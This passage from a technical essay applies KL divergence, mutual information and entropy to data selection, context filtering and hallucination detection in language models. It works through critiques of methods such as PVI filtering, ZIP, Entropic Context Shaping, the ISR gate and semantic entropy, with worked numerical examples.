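The growth rate is highest at $f = 0.8$, where it equals 0.531, the mutual information between the wire and the results. If the wire works like the partial cue, the gambler bets everything when a result arrives and nothing otherwise, and the growth rate is 0.6. Here, ranking the two wires by mutual information gives the correct order.

When a gambler bets at fixed odds with no bookmaker's cut, the best plan is to divide the capital among the outcomes in proportion to their true probabilities $P$. A gambler who divides it according to $Q$ instead loses exactly $\mathrm{KL}(P \parallel Q)$ of growth per bet. If the true probabilities of A, B and C are (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and the gambler bets (0.2, 0.6, 0.2), the loss is 0.861 nats, so the capital's growth factor per round is only 42% of the best attainable. Text compression has the same structure, since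 surprisals add up over a file just as log-returns add up over bets.

The result depends on reinvestment. Kelly imagines that the gambler's wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings. He should then maximise the expected profit on each bet. The noisy wire earns 80 cents a week and the partial wire 60, so the ranking reverses. An assistant deciding whether to answer a question is usually closer to this gambler, because its stakes on the next question don't grow with its success on this one. When that is so, there is no direct reason to treat KL and mutual information as measures of what an answer is worth.

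### One reply and five hundred

Divergence also helps in deciding which of two distributions produced some data. Suppose a model included a bulleted list in 50% of its replies, and after further training it includes one in 60%. If the presence of a list is the only visible difference, the KL between the two versions is about 0.02 nats in either direction.

A detector that sees one reply and has to say whether the new version wrote it has a true-positive rate and a false-positive rate. The gap between the two rates can't exceed the total variation distance, because "the detector fires" is a single event. Pinsker's inequality then gives

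$$\text{TPR} - \text{FPR} \le \mathrm{TV} \le \sqrt{0.02/2} = 0.1$$

This holds for every possible detector. The best one here flags any reply that contains a list, which is 60% of the new version's replies and 50% of the old version's. If both versions were equally likely beforehand, a reply with a list raises the probability of the new version from 50% to only 54.5%.

For independent outputs, KL adds up, so 500 replies have a divergence of about 10 nats. Stein's lemma gives this total a direct interpretation. If a test may raise a false alarm at some fixed rate, the smallest possible probability of a miss falls with the number of outputs $n$ roughly as

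$$e^{-n\,\mathrm{KL}(P_{\text{old}} \parallel P_{\text{new}})}$$

For 500 outputs this is near $e^{-10}$, or about 1 in 22,000.

The lemma gives only the rate at which the error declines for large samples, so the actual error at 500 can be well above $e^{-10}$. In a sample of that size, we would expect about 250 lists from the old version and 300 from the new one. A test that reports the new version at 269 or more lists has a false-alarm rate of about 5% and misses the new version about 0.2% of the time, roughly forty times $e^{-10}$. If both kinds of error matter equally, a cutoff near 275 gives an average error of about 1.2%. The exponential bound that Hellman and Raviv analyse covers both kinds of error together and guarantees an average of at most 4% here.

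With any of these figures, a KL of 0.02 nats is enough to tell the versions apart with confidence from 500 replies, but a single reply gives almost no evidence of which version produced it. The replies must be independent. Five hundred sentences from one conversation would provide much less evidence, because they share a topic and a style.

### Base rates

A detector with a much larger gap between its rates can still be wrong most of the time when it fires. Suppose 5% of a model's answers are wrong, and a filter catches 80% of the wrong answers while also flagging 10% of the right ones. Out of 1,000 answers:

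| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Right | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 135 flags, or 30%, are correct. If 20% of answers were wrong, 67% of the same filter's flags would be correct. Bertschinger and Rauh point out that, in general, an agent must know or estimate the prior probabilities as well as the signal's behaviour to choose the best action. A filter tuned on a benchmark full of hard questions can therefore produce a larger share of wrong flags on everyday questions, even if its detection and false-alarm rates stay the same.

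The flagged answers are right about 70% of the time, so by the reject-option rule, withholding them raises the total score only if a wrong answer loses more than about 2.4 times what a right answer gains. If a right answer gains 1 point and a wrong answer loses 10, the filter raises the total score on the 1,000 answers from 450 to 755. If a wrong answer loses only 1 point, the filter lowers the score from 900 to 845.

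## Filters that are scored against a known answer

If the right answer is already known, a filter can use a signed score, such as how much a passage raises or lowers the probability of that answer. People who build training sets often have such an answer, because their data come with labels or with a sample of the text they want, but an assistant answering a live question usually doesn't. This difference causes problems for two recent proposals for filtering passages and answers.

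### Choosing training data

One early rule comes from Moore and Lewis (2010), in *Intelligent Selection of Language Model Training Data*. Suppose we want a model of medical text and have a small medical sample and a huge general collection. We train one small language model on each, then score every sentence $s$ in the general collection by the difference between its average surprisals per word:

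$$\text{score}(s) = H_{\text{medical}}(s) - H_{\text{general}}(s)$$

The rule keeps sentences that score below a threshold. A sentence about kidney function might average 7 bits per word under the medical model and 10 under the general one, for a score of 7 − 10 = −3. "Thank you very much" is easy for both models to predict, so its score is near zero, although its medical surprisal alone would make it look like a good choice. If both models were exact, the negated score averaged over medical text would be the KL divergence per word from medical to general text.

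Xie and colleagues (2023) use the same ratio differently in a method called DSIR. As *Data Checklist* describes it, DSIR estimates importance weights from simple features of the two collections and selects a subset whose distribution resembles the target's. An importance weight is the probability of a document's features in the target text divided by their probability in the raw text, so its logarithm is the Moore–Lewis difference with the sign reversed. DSIR samples documents according to these weights, so a document with a middling weight may be selected, whereas a threshold would exclude it. Both methods need a sample of the desired text, and neither provides a way to check whether that sample was well chosen.

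Pointwise V-information (PVI) can score examples that have labels. *Data Checklist* uses it to filter preference data, which are pairs of responses marked to show which one people preferred. It computes each example's PVI with T5-base, a small Google model, and drops the example if the value is below zero, which means that the input made the correct output look less likely.

They then used direct preference optimization (DPO) to train Mistral-7B, a much larger model, on what remained. DPO raises the probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones. Preference accuracy in the table is the share of test pairs in which the trained model gives the preferred response the higher probability. Reward accuracy compares how much training raised the probability of each response.

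| Dataset | Selection | Pairs | Reward accuracy | Preference accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-harmless | None | 43,000 | 72.74% | 60.42% |
| HH-harmless | Drop PVI below 0 | 35,000 | 73.53% | 64.63% |
| HH-harmless | Random | 35,000 | 71.40% | 60.72% |
| UltraFeedback | None | 61,000 | 72.35% | 55.05% |
| UltraFeedback | Drop PVI below 0 | 34,000 | 71.00% | 55.50% |

On HH-harmless, a set of human judgements about harmful replies, the filter raised preference accuracy by 4.2 points, while dropping the same number of pairs at random changed little. The 0.8-point gain in reward accuracy could be noise unless the test set is large. On UltraFeedback, where the preferences come from GPT-4's scores, the filter removed almost half the pairs with little change in accuracy. There is no random selection of the same size for comparison, so the filter may have removed the right pairs, or any half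 of the data may have worked equally well.

Zero is a natural threshold for PVI but may not be the best one. When the researchers split UltraFeedback into five equal slices by PVI and trained on each separately, the lowest slice was the least useful, and the middle and upper-middle slices gave the highest reward accuracy. A rule that also dropped some of the easiest examples might do better.

V-information can also reveal a problem that a simpler rule then fixes. In a set of Reddit preferences, the difference in length between the two responses provided 0.066 bits of usable information about which one people preferred, compared with 0.117 bits for the full text. Instead of filtering by PVI, the researchers dropped every pair in which one response was more than twice as long as the other. The trained model's average response length fell from 108.8 words to 56.6, and its preference accuracy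 fell by only 0.11%.

In *Learning Invariant Representations for Sentiment Analysis*, Bouvier, Very and colleagues (2019) deliberately made their data worse by strengthening the link between a review's text and the product it describes. They wanted to test whether a sentiment classifier would rely on clues about the product. They estimated each review's contribution to the mutual information between text and product, then discarded the lowest quarter of contributions and, in a second round, the lowest third. On Yelp, this reduced 103,000 reviews to 48,000 and raised the estimated mutual information from 1.68 to 2.86. Across four datasets, the classifier's accuracy on products absent from its training data was still at least 96.9% of its accuracy on familiar products. Discarding the highest contributions instead would remove the reviews that identify their product most clearly, so which end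 to discard depends on the filter's purpose.

All these rules score examples one at a time, so they can keep many good examples that all teach the same thing. *Entropy Law* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2024) instead scores sets of examples by how much an ordinary file compressor shrinks them. The score is the compression ratio, the original size divided by the compressed size, so repetitive data have a high ratio. A compressed length is a total surprisal under the compressor's implicit model of text, so a low ratio means a high cross-entropy per character.

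Finding the subset with the lowest ratio would require trying a huge number of combinations, so their method, ZIP, builds one greedily. It takes a pool of examples that individually compress badly, keeps those that give the lowest ratio when added to the data already selected, and from these picks a few that also differ from each other. It repeats this until the set is large enough. ZIP needs no language model, and Yin and colleagues report that it outperformed selection by quality scores for several models and stages of training.

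Their argument assumes that the average quality of the data stays the same, which ZIP cannot check. Random letters from a 26-letter alphabet need at least 4.7 bits each, so at 8 bits per stored character their compression ratio cannot go much above 1.7. The best custom compressor for Wikipedia in Lin and Tegmark's comparison used 1.3 bits per character, a ratio of about 6. A rule that selected only for low ratios would therefore choose random letters over Wikipedia. Unlike epiplexity, compressed size alone doesn't distinguish structure a model can learn from noise it can't.

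### A passage that moves the answer the wrong way

Entropic Context Shaping (ECS), Kim's method for choosing what an assistant should keep from a long conversation, is meant to use KL as a filter. But KL cannot distinguish a passage that helps from one that misleads, a difficulty Kim calls the direction problem. Suppose that A is the correct answer and that two passages each move the model from the same starting point:

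| | A | B | C | KL from the start | Change in log-probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No passage | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | – | – |
| Helpful passage | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.861 | +1.386 |
| Misleading passage | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.861 | −0.693 |

The KL values are equal because the two new distributions differ only by swapping A and C, which started with the same probability. Any threshold on KL therefore keeps both passages or rejects both. Kim's own example is a question about where the 2021 Super Bowl took place, with one passage that correctly names Tampa and another that incorrectly names Glendale, Arizona.

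The rule that ECS actually states therefore doesn't use KL. With $C$ for the existing context, $u$ for the candidate passage and $a^*$ for the correct answer, the passage's utility is

$$U = \log P(a^* \mid C, u) - \log P(a^* \mid C) - \lambda |u|$$

The last term is an optional penalty for length. The assistant keeps the passage if $U$ exceeds a threshold. If the correct answer is unknown, the rule replaces $U$ with a language model's judgement, based on its existing knowledge, of whether the passage contains accurate information for answering the question.

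A model can make that judgement about the Super Bowl if it learned the answer in training. But if a user said in a private conversation in March that her sister had moved to Lisbon, general knowledge won't show whether that is true. Kim evaluates ECS on selecting from conversation histories, where the model has little relevant knowledge on which to base a substitute for the correct answer.

The evaluation has two parts. In LoCoMo, the task is to find the turns that contain the evidence for an answer, in conversations of about 400 turns. In LongMemEval, it is to find the right session among about 50, each some 6,000 tokens long. The comparison methods ignore the model's predictions. TF-IDF counts shared words and gives rare words more weight, and the dense method compares vectors that represent the meaning of each text. The scores are F1, which combines precision (the share of selected items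 that are correct) and recall (the share of correct items selected):

| Method | LoCoMo (turns) | LongMemEval (sessions) |
|---|---|---|
| ECS with Llama-3.1-8B | 0.265 | 0.139 |
| ECS with Qwen2.5-7B | 0.020 | 0.152 |
| TF-IDF | 0.154 | 0.649 |
| Dense vectors | – | 0.591 |
| Random choice | 0.003 | 0.024 |

ECS beats TF-IDF in only one of its four results, and in that one only about a quarter of the selected turns were correct. With Qwen, a model of similar size, ECS did far worse than TF-IDF on the same conversations. Kim suggests that the models' probabilities differ in how informative they are, and that a whole session contains too much irrelevant text for the signal to remain detectable. Both explanations are plausible, but a user would still have to test ECS on labelled examples for each new model.

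The experiment tested how well each method ranks passages, not how well it filters them with a threshold. For each question, every method selected exactly as many passages as the correct set contained, so precision, recall and F1 were equal. In use, an assistant doesn't know how many passages are correct and has to choose a cutoff.

It is unclear which score the experiments used for ranking. The algorithm specifies the change in the correct answer's log-probability, but Kim's analysis of the results describes the score as the KL from the prediction without the passage to the one with it. If the experiments used KL, the direction problem applies to them, though it may matter little when few turns are false. If they used the signed change, ECS had access to the correct answer while TF-IDF had only the question, so the one favourable comparison was unfair.

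Scoring passages separately also causes a problem when an answer depends on two of them. In the earlier example with two coin flips, $Y$ is 1 if the coins differ, and knowing only one coin leaves the odds on $Y$ at 50–50. If one passage reports the first coin and another reports the second, each has zero utility when added alone. The rule therefore discards the first passage before the second arrives, although the two together determine $Y$.

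### Why irrelevant text can still move a model

Kim also offers a theorem about red herrings, passages that are new but have no bearing on the question. The paper's example is a maths problem about a train, with an added sentence about the conductor's years of work and taste for jazz. The theorem is that if a passage is independent of the query given the context, then, under unspecified "regularity conditions", the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without the passage is less than a small number $\epsilon$. In the proof sketch, Kim uses the data processing inequality to argue that such a passage cannot add to the mutual information with the answer.

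The premise concerns the true distribution, while the conclusion concerns the model's. Write $P$ for the true distribution of answers and $M$ for the model's. Irrelevance means that $P(y \mid C,u) = P(y \mid C)$, which places no restriction on $M$. If the model is within a total variation distance $\delta$ of the truth both with and without the passage, then

$$\mathrm{TV}\big(M(\cdot \mid C,u),\, M(\cdot \mid C)\big) \le 2\delta$$

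because each prediction is at most $\delta$ from the same true distribution. This is about as much as independence can give. It helps only if $\delta$ is small with the irrelevant passage in view, in other words if the passage doesn't distract the model much. Even then it doesn't bound KL, which can be very large when total variation distance is small.

Irrelevant text can distract language models. In the pronoun study by Kumar and colleagues, a sentence about one person's gender substantially changed the pronoun that five models chose for someone else. Kim cites similar evidence from a study in which red herrings in puzzles from a British quiz show "fixated" language models. A filter that keeps passages with a high KL could therefore select the irrelevant passages that distract the model most.

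The signed rule works better because it rejects a distraction that lowers the correct answer's probability, though it would still accept a distraction that raises that probability. Kim's extension to several tokens adds up KL over the steps of a generated answer, which makes false alarms more likely if irrelevant text has even a slight effect at each step. For example, a shift of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 0.5 nats over 50 tokens.

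### The ISR gate

*Predictable Compression Failures* (Chlon, Karim and Awada, ICML 2026) proposes a rule for deciding when a model should answer a question with a checkable outcome, such as whether a set of retrieved passages supports or refutes a claim. The order of the passages shouldn't affect the answer, but it often does, so the rule compares results across several orderings of the same passages.

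Let $q_k$ be the model's probability of the outcome of interest given order $k$, let $\bar q$ be the average of $q_k$ over orders, and let $p$ be the outcome's probability under a reference distribution. Let $\mathrm{kl}(p \parallel q)$ be the KL divergence between two-outcome distributions that assign the outcome probabilities $p$ and $q$, using the same formula as in the pronoun study but in nats.

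The paper's central theorem, which it calls the Expectation-level Decompression Law, is then

$$\bar\Delta = \mathbb{E}_k\big[\mathrm{KL}(P \parallel S_k)\big] \ge \mathrm{kl}(p \parallel \bar q)$$

where $P$ is the reference distribution over full outputs and $S_k$ is the model's distribution for order $k$. The proof has two steps. Averaging the model's distributions can't increase the divergence from $P$, because KL is convex in its second argument. Merging all outputs into two groups, those that satisfy the condition and those that don't, can't increase it either, by the data processing inequality. For example, if $p$ is 0.95 and two orders give 0.1 and 0.5, the individual divergences are 1.994 and 0.495 nats, with an average of 1.244. The divergence from the averaged prediction of 0.3 is only 0.963.

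Chlon and colleagues call the left-hand side an information budget and build the decision rule from it as follows:

1. Set a target reliability $p^*$, such as 0.95 for an error rate of 5%.
2. Present the evidence in $m$ different orders and record each $q_k$.
3. Compute the budget $\bar\Delta$ as the average of $\mathrm{kl}(p_{\text{ref}} \parallel q_k)$, capping each term at 6 nats. Here $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability that the reference gives to the outcome.
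4. Compute the required budget, called Bits-to-Trust (B2T), as $\mathrm{kl}(p^* \parallel q_{\text{lo}})$, where $q_{\text{lo}}$ is the lowest of the $q_k$.
5. Divide the budget by B2T to get the Information Sufficiency Ratio (ISR). Answer if it is at least 1, and otherwise abstain or look for more evidence.

The paper's worked example uses a target of 0.95 and a budget of 2.0 nats. If the lowest probability is 0.10, B2T is 1.994 nats, the ratio is 1.00 and the system answers. If the lowest probability is 0.02, B2T is 3.519 nats, the ratio is 0.57 and the system abstains.

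The step from the theorem to the rule is harder to justify. The theorem gives a minimum divergence between a reference and a model, so a larger $\bar\Delta$ means the model's predictions are further from the reference, yet the rule treats a larger $\bar\Delta$ as a reason to trust the model. The paper also inverts the inequality to find the highest reliability $p$ that a given budget allows, which is 0.951 for an average probability of 0.10 and a budget of 2.0 nats. The paper's Risk-of-Hallucination is one minus this maximum, so it is the lowest risk consistent with the budget, and the actual risk may be much higher.

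### Three experiments with the gate's measures

In the first experiment, Qwen2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B answered 3,059 binary questions. Each question came with between 3 and 60 pieces of evidence, presented in 16 different orders. Chlon and colleagues had proved that the average deviation from $\bar q$ grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of pieces if moving one piece from rank $t$ to $t+1$ changes the model's log-odds by an amount that shrinks like $1/t$. They report that the deviations grew roughly logarithmically.

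Part of that increase comes from the design, which shuffled pieces only within six consecutive bands. With six pieces or fewer, nothing could move, and with more pieces there was more room to move. Full shuffling with GPT-4.1-mini also gave a logarithmic trend, so the design doesn't explain the whole increase. The units of the slope reported for Qwen, 0.377 per unit of log, are unclear. If the logarithms are natural, the slope implies a rise of 1.13 between 3 and 60 pieces, but the average deviation of a probability from its mean can't exceed 0.5.

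Averaging predictions over the orders reduced surprisal by 0.104 nats for Qwen and 0.010 for Llama. Because surprisal is convex in probability, averaging cannot increase it in this comparison, so only the size of the reduction is informative. The test scored the label that the model preferred in the original order, which wasn't necessarily the correct one.

The second experiment fixed the evidence at four pieces and randomly varied how many of them supported the answer, from none to three. With three supporting pieces rather than none, the answer rate was 37.5 percentage points higher, accuracy was 45.6 points higher, and the hallucination rate was 17.6 points lower. Because the number of supporting pieces was random and the length was constant, this is good evidence that relevant passages caused the improvement.

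The budget fell by 0.375 nats for each piece of supporting evidence, which Chlon and colleagues count as an improvement. With known answers, the budget is essentially the model's loss, the average surprisal of the correct outcome, so it should fall when the evidence is good. But the budget is also the numerator in the gate's ratio, where a decrease counts against answering.

The third experiment tested the gate itself on 528 held-out questions, using a Gemma-2-9B model that the researchers had fine-tuned on four of the five benchmarks the questions came from. They fixed the threshold of 1, the six orders and the cap before scoring. The gate abstained on 24.1% of questions, and the hallucination rate was between 0.0% and 0.7%. In 96.2% of cases, the system either answered when the model was right by the paper's binary criterion or abstained when the model was wrong. This figure was 94.7% with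 three orders and 97.1% with twelve.

Accuracy on the questions answered was 80.5%, so about one answer in five was wrong on the underlying task despite the low hallucination rate. According to the paper, its binary criterion and task accuracy need not coincide. The figures imply about 401 answers and 127 abstentions, and the 96.2% corresponds to about 20 mismatches. If none of the answers counted as a hallucination, all 20 mismatches were unnecessary abstentions, and a system that always answered would have matched the outcome about 80% of the time.

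The decisions also depended on the answer key. In this audit, $p_{\text{ref}}$ was 1 for the correct outcome, so the gate's numerator was the average of $-\ln q_k$, where $q_k$ is the probability the model gave to the correct outcome. The numerator therefore can't be computed for a question whose answer is not yet known.

### What the printed rule does

It is easy to calculate what the rule does with the answer key when every order gives the same probability. With a target of 0.95, the algorithm as printed gives:

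| Probability of the correct outcome | Budget (nats) | B2T (nats) | ISR | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.605 | 4.177 | 1.10 | Answer |
| 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.495 | 1.40 | Answer |
| 0.90 | 0.105 | 0.017 | 6.3 | Answer |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.041 | 0.24 | Abstain |

In the first row the model is 99% sure of the wrong outcome, and the rule tells it to answer. In the last it is 99% sure of the right one, and the rule tells it to abstain. The pattern isn't limited to these four values. Setting the cap aside and subtracting B2T from the budget shows that the rule answers whenever

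$$\ln\frac{q}{1-q} \le \frac{H(p^*)}{1-p^*}$$

where $H(p^*)$ is the entropy of a choice with probabilities $p^*$ and $1-p^*$. For a target of 0.95, the right-hand side is $0.1985/0.05 = 3.97$, which corresponds to $q = 0.981$. The system therefore answers whenever the correct outcome has a probability of up to about 0.981 and abstains above that. The 6-nat cap adds a second region of abstention, but only below about 0.0015.

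The last row is also affected because KL doesn't show whether $q_{\text{lo}}$ is above or below the target. B2T measures the distance from the target to $q_{\text{lo}}$, which grows again once $q_{\text{lo}}$ passes the target. A model therefore needs a positive budget even when it already exceeds the required reliability. The paper argues that using the lowest probability makes the rule cautious, but this argument applies only to averages up to the target.

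The system can abstain when the orders disagree. It does so if five orders give 0.99 and one gives 0.01, which makes the ratio 0.19, and also if five give 0.01 and one gives 0.99, which makes it 0.92. The printed rule can catch answers that depend heavily on the order of the evidence. It doesn't catch a model that is wrong in every order, even though Chlon and colleagues say the gate is designed to reject stable errors caused by inadequate evidence.

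These calculations are hard to reconcile with a 96.2% match. Disagreement could explain part of it, because averaging over orders gained 0.82 nats in the audit, far more than in the first experiment. But the rule would also have had to let the model answer nearly all the questions that it got right with high confidence.

A table in the paper's appendix suggests that the paper's code differs from the printed algorithm. There, the budget rises from 0.83 to 2.95 nats as the average probability goes from 0 to 1, and B2T is zero at a probability of 1. Under the printed formulas with a known correct answer, the budget would instead fall to zero at a probability of 1, and B2T would be nonzero. A budget that rises with the model's support for the correct outcome would make the gate behave sensibly, but the paper doesn't give a formula for one.

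### Where the reference would come from

Chlon and colleagues acknowledge that the reference is often unavailable before the model answers, and they restrict their claims to cases where something can supply it. They describe three such cases. In the first, the model makes a yes-or-no decision that a database or fixed rules can also determine. In the second, it chooses from a list, and a tool returns the correct option. In the third, it drafts something checkable, such as code, and tests check the draft before anyone sees it. They say the method does not cover questions whose outcome can't be checked.

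This answers the objection that the gate always needs an answer key from a benchmark, but it also makes the gate less useful, because in the first two cases the system already has the correct decision and could return it. The gate might still help decide whether the model understands the evidence well enough to write an explanation of that decision. That would require a score that rises with agreement between the model and the reference, but the printed ratio falls below 1 when agreement is nearly complete.

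The third case shows the problem most clearly. Suppose the code fails its tests, so $p_{\text{ref}}$ is 0, but a second model predicts in every order that the code has a 90% chance of passing. The budget is then $-\ln 0.1 = 2.303$ nats, B2T is 0.017 and the ratio is about 138, so the rule as printed releases the code. If the code passes and the second model predicts a 99% chance of passing, the ratio is 0.24 and the rule withholds the code. Releasing code when it passes the tests would be simpler and avoid both mistakes.

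A checker that returns a probability instead of a verdict doesn't solve this. If it gives a calibrated 90% and the model also gives 90% in every order, the budget is zero and the system abstains. The same happens whenever the model agrees perfectly with the checker, unless their shared probability equals the target. In that case B2T is also zero and the ratio is undefined.

Software based on the method also runs on questions without an answer key. It uses the model's own response to the full prompt as the reference and compares it with the responses to prompts that have the evidence or key names removed. A large budget then shows that the removed material changed the model's response, but not that the response is correct. In an example from deepset, whose Haystack software includes a version of the calculator, a question about the 2019 Nobel Prize in Physics has a budget of 8.21 nats, a B2T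 of 1.89 and a ratio of 4.33, and the system answers. That budget is above the 6-nat cap used in the audit. The audit's 96.2% relied on the correct answers, so it doesn't show how reliable the software is without them.

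## Filters that use only the model's own uncertainty

The ISR gate needs a reference that can already settle the question, which an assistant answering a live question seldom has. Two other methods work without a reference. One measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, and the other asks the model the same question several times and checks whether the answers agree. Both measure the model's uncertainty, so they can catch an error only if the model is uncertain when making it.

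### Entropy over tokens and over meanings

Token entropy is the entropy of the next-token distribution at one position in an answer. Suppose someone asks for the capital of France, and the model starts its answer with "Paris", "It" or "The" with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The token entropy is 1.03 nats, close to the maximum of 1.10 for three options. But the three openings may lead to "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital is Paris", in which case all of this uncertainty is about wording.

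Semantic entropy leaves out the wording. The calculation has three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the same question.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, so that neither could be true without the other.
3. Estimate the probability of each group and take the entropy over the groups.

The entailment check has to include the question, because a one-word answer like "Paris" makes a statement only in context. It means the same as "The capital of France is Paris" when it answers "What is the capital of France?" Entailment also has to hold in both directions, because "1 October 1998" entails "1998" but not vice versa.

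The simplest version uses each group's share of the samples as its probability. If ten samples fall into groups of 7, 2 and 1, the semantic entropy is

$$-(0.7\ln 0.7 + 0.2\ln 0.2 + 0.1\ln 0.1) = 0.80 \text{ nats}$$

If all ten answers have different wordings, the entropy over the exact strings is $\ln 10 = 2.30$ nats. The other 1.50 nats come from wording, because

$$H(\text{string}) = H(\text{meaning}) + H(\text{string} \mid \text{meaning})$$

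Ten samples with the same wrong meaning have a semantic entropy of 0, just as ten correct samples with the same meaning do, so any threshold that accepts the correct answers also accepts the wrong ones. The estimate can also be 0 when the model is uncertain. If a model gives other meanings a total probability of 26%, all ten samples will have its most likely meaning about 5% of the time.

### The test on short answers

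*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) is the best-known test of the method. Three of its four authors had introduced the measure a year earlier. The paper's claim is limited to confabulations, defined as answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes answered KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D.

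The researchers tested six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on five sets of questions, covering trivia, general knowledge, the life sciences, real Google searches and simple maths problems. Some of these questions come with passages, which the researchers withheld because the models made too few mistakes to study when they had them. For each question, they calculated the entropy from ten answers sampled at normal randomness and used an eleventh, sampled at low randomness, as the model's actual answer. They used GPT-3.5 to determine which answers entailed each other.

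AUROC is here the chance that a wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a right one. Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and dataset, the results were:

| Method | AUROC | Labelled examples |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 | None |
| P(True): ask the model whether its answer is true | 0.698 | A few, in the prompt |
| Entropy over exact strings | 0.691 | None |
| Classifier on the model's final internal state | 0.687 | A training set |

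The gap between semantic entropy and string entropy shows how much the grouping helps. Semantic entropy scored between 0.78 and 0.81 for every model family and size. P(True) seemed to improve as models grew, and Farquhar and colleagues suggest it might become more competitive for very capable models.

They say that semantic entropy doesn't address errors that a model makes consistently because of false training data, faulty reasoning or training that rewards misleading answers. Their test still counted every wrong answer as one to catch, so they describe the scores as a lower bound on how well the method detects confabulations. This is fair, but someone who relies on the answers wants to avoid all errors, and for that purpose 0.79 is the relevant score. The researchers also infer that confabulations are a main source of error, because semantic entropy outperformed methods that can detect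 other kinds. That inference applies to the models they tested, answering from memory. Other models, or the same ones with documents to read, may make a different mix of errors.

Grouping answers by meaning also requires deciding how much detail matters. One model sometimes dated the launch of BSkyB's digital service to 1 October 1998 and sometimes only to 1998. The method put these answers in separate groups and wrongly flagged a confabulation. The same grouping would have been right for a question about the exact day.

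Longer texts need an extra step, because two versions of a biography may differ only in which facts they mention. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write about 21 people and extracted 150 factual claims. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three more times, and the claim's score was the average semantic entropy over its questions. This detected false claims better than P(True) or asking the model about the claim. But once the most suspect 20% of claims were rejected, the remaining claims were slightly more accurate with P(True) than with semantic entropy. With only 21 people, that small difference could easily be chance.

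### Uncertainty about the world and disagreement between models

Semantic entropy can be high even when a model knows the subject, because some questions have several correct answers. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Semantics*, give the example of a question about how many jurors sit in a criminal trial, for which 6, 7, 12 and 15 are all acceptable because the number depends on the jurisdiction. A model that knew this could give different answers on different attempts without being wrong.

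Statisticians call uncertainty aleatoric if it would remain even with perfect knowledge of the process that produces the outcomes, and epistemic if more data could remove it. Samples from one model don't separate the two, and Farquhar and colleagues don't try to. The usual method compares the predictions of several models. If $Y$ is the answer and $\Theta$ is the probability distribution that a randomly chosen model predicts for it, then

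$$H(Y) = H(Y \mid \Theta) + I(Y;\Theta)$$

$H(Y)$ is the entropy of the models' average prediction and stands for total uncertainty. $H(Y \mid \Theta)$ is the average entropy of their separate predictions and stands for aleatoric uncertainty. The mutual information is the average KL divergence from each model's prediction to the average prediction, and it stands for epistemic uncertainty. For a yes-or-no question, in bits:

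| Probability of "yes" | Total | Conditional entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 from both models | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 from one model, 1 from the other | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Anything from 0 to 1, all equally plausible | 1 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| 0 from both models | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, every model gives each outcome a probability of 50%. In the second, each model gives one outcome a probability of 100%, but the models differ on which one. The third row comes from averaging the entropy of a yes-or-no choice uniformly over all probabilities from 0 to 1, which gives $1/(2\ln 2) = 0.72$ bits.

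In *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) argue that a measure of epistemic uncertainty should be highest in the third row, because treating every probability as equally plausible is the standard way to represent complete ignorance. Mutual information is instead highest in the second row, where the observer has already ruled out every probability except 0 and 1. They conclude that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses rather than ignorance.

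They also show that the measure changes when the range of a belief shifts but its width stays the same. They report 0.04 bits for probabilities spread evenly from 0.3 to 0.7, and 0.08 bits for probabilities spread evenly from 0.45 to 0.85. Working out the integrals gives 0.039 and 0.043 bits, so the effect is real but much smaller than reported.

One reply is that mutual information correctly measures something different, namely how much one observed outcome is expected to reveal about $\Theta$. A single outcome shows which of two certain, opposed models is right, but a completely ignorant observer learns little from it. The measure came into machine learning as a way to choose which example to label next, where this expected gain is what matters, and Wimmer and colleagues acknowledge the difference in purpose. The order reverses with more data, since ten outcomes would give the ignorant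 observer 1.23 bits about the probability, while someone choosing between the two opposed models can never learn more than 1 bit.

Another reply is that a uniform distribution may be the wrong way to represent ignorance, because it also represents knowing that all the possibilities are equally likely. Wimmer and colleagues take this seriously, and their list of alternatives includes representations other than a single probability distribution, such as a credal set, which is an unweighted set of distributions that the observer can't rule out. Another option is to keep the probabilities and look for a measure with better properties.

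They also question whether epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty should add up to total uncertainty. Before any data arrive, total and epistemic uncertainty should both be at their maximum. If both are measured on the same scale, this leaves no aleatoric uncertainty, even if the outcome really is a coin toss. They suggest that total minus epistemic uncertainty is at best a lower bound on aleatoric uncertainty.

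Their experiments with image classifiers show similar problems in practice. On one standard photo dataset, the estimate of aleatoric uncertainty fell as the training set grew, although the true randomness of the labels can't depend on how many images a model has seen. When the researchers shrank the images to 3 by 3 pixels, accuracy fell sharply, but the mutual information between ten separately trained networks hardly changed.

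The split is less useful for deciding whether to answer than for deciding what to do instead. The reject-option rule depends only on the probability that the answer is right, whatever the source of the doubt. But a model that doesn't answer should ask for clarification if the question is ambiguous, and search if it lacks the knowledge. As the last row of the table shows, comparing models doesn't help if they all learned the same falsehood.

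### Signals from a single answer

Sampling ten answers takes about ten times as much computation as generating one, so a score that needs only one answer is attractive. The simplest is the average token entropy, but it doesn't show how the uncertainty is spread across tokens. An answer with ten tokens at 0.5 nats each has the same average as one with nine tokens at 0.1 nats and one at 4.1. The second pattern might mean that the model wrote a fluent sentence but guessed the date in it.

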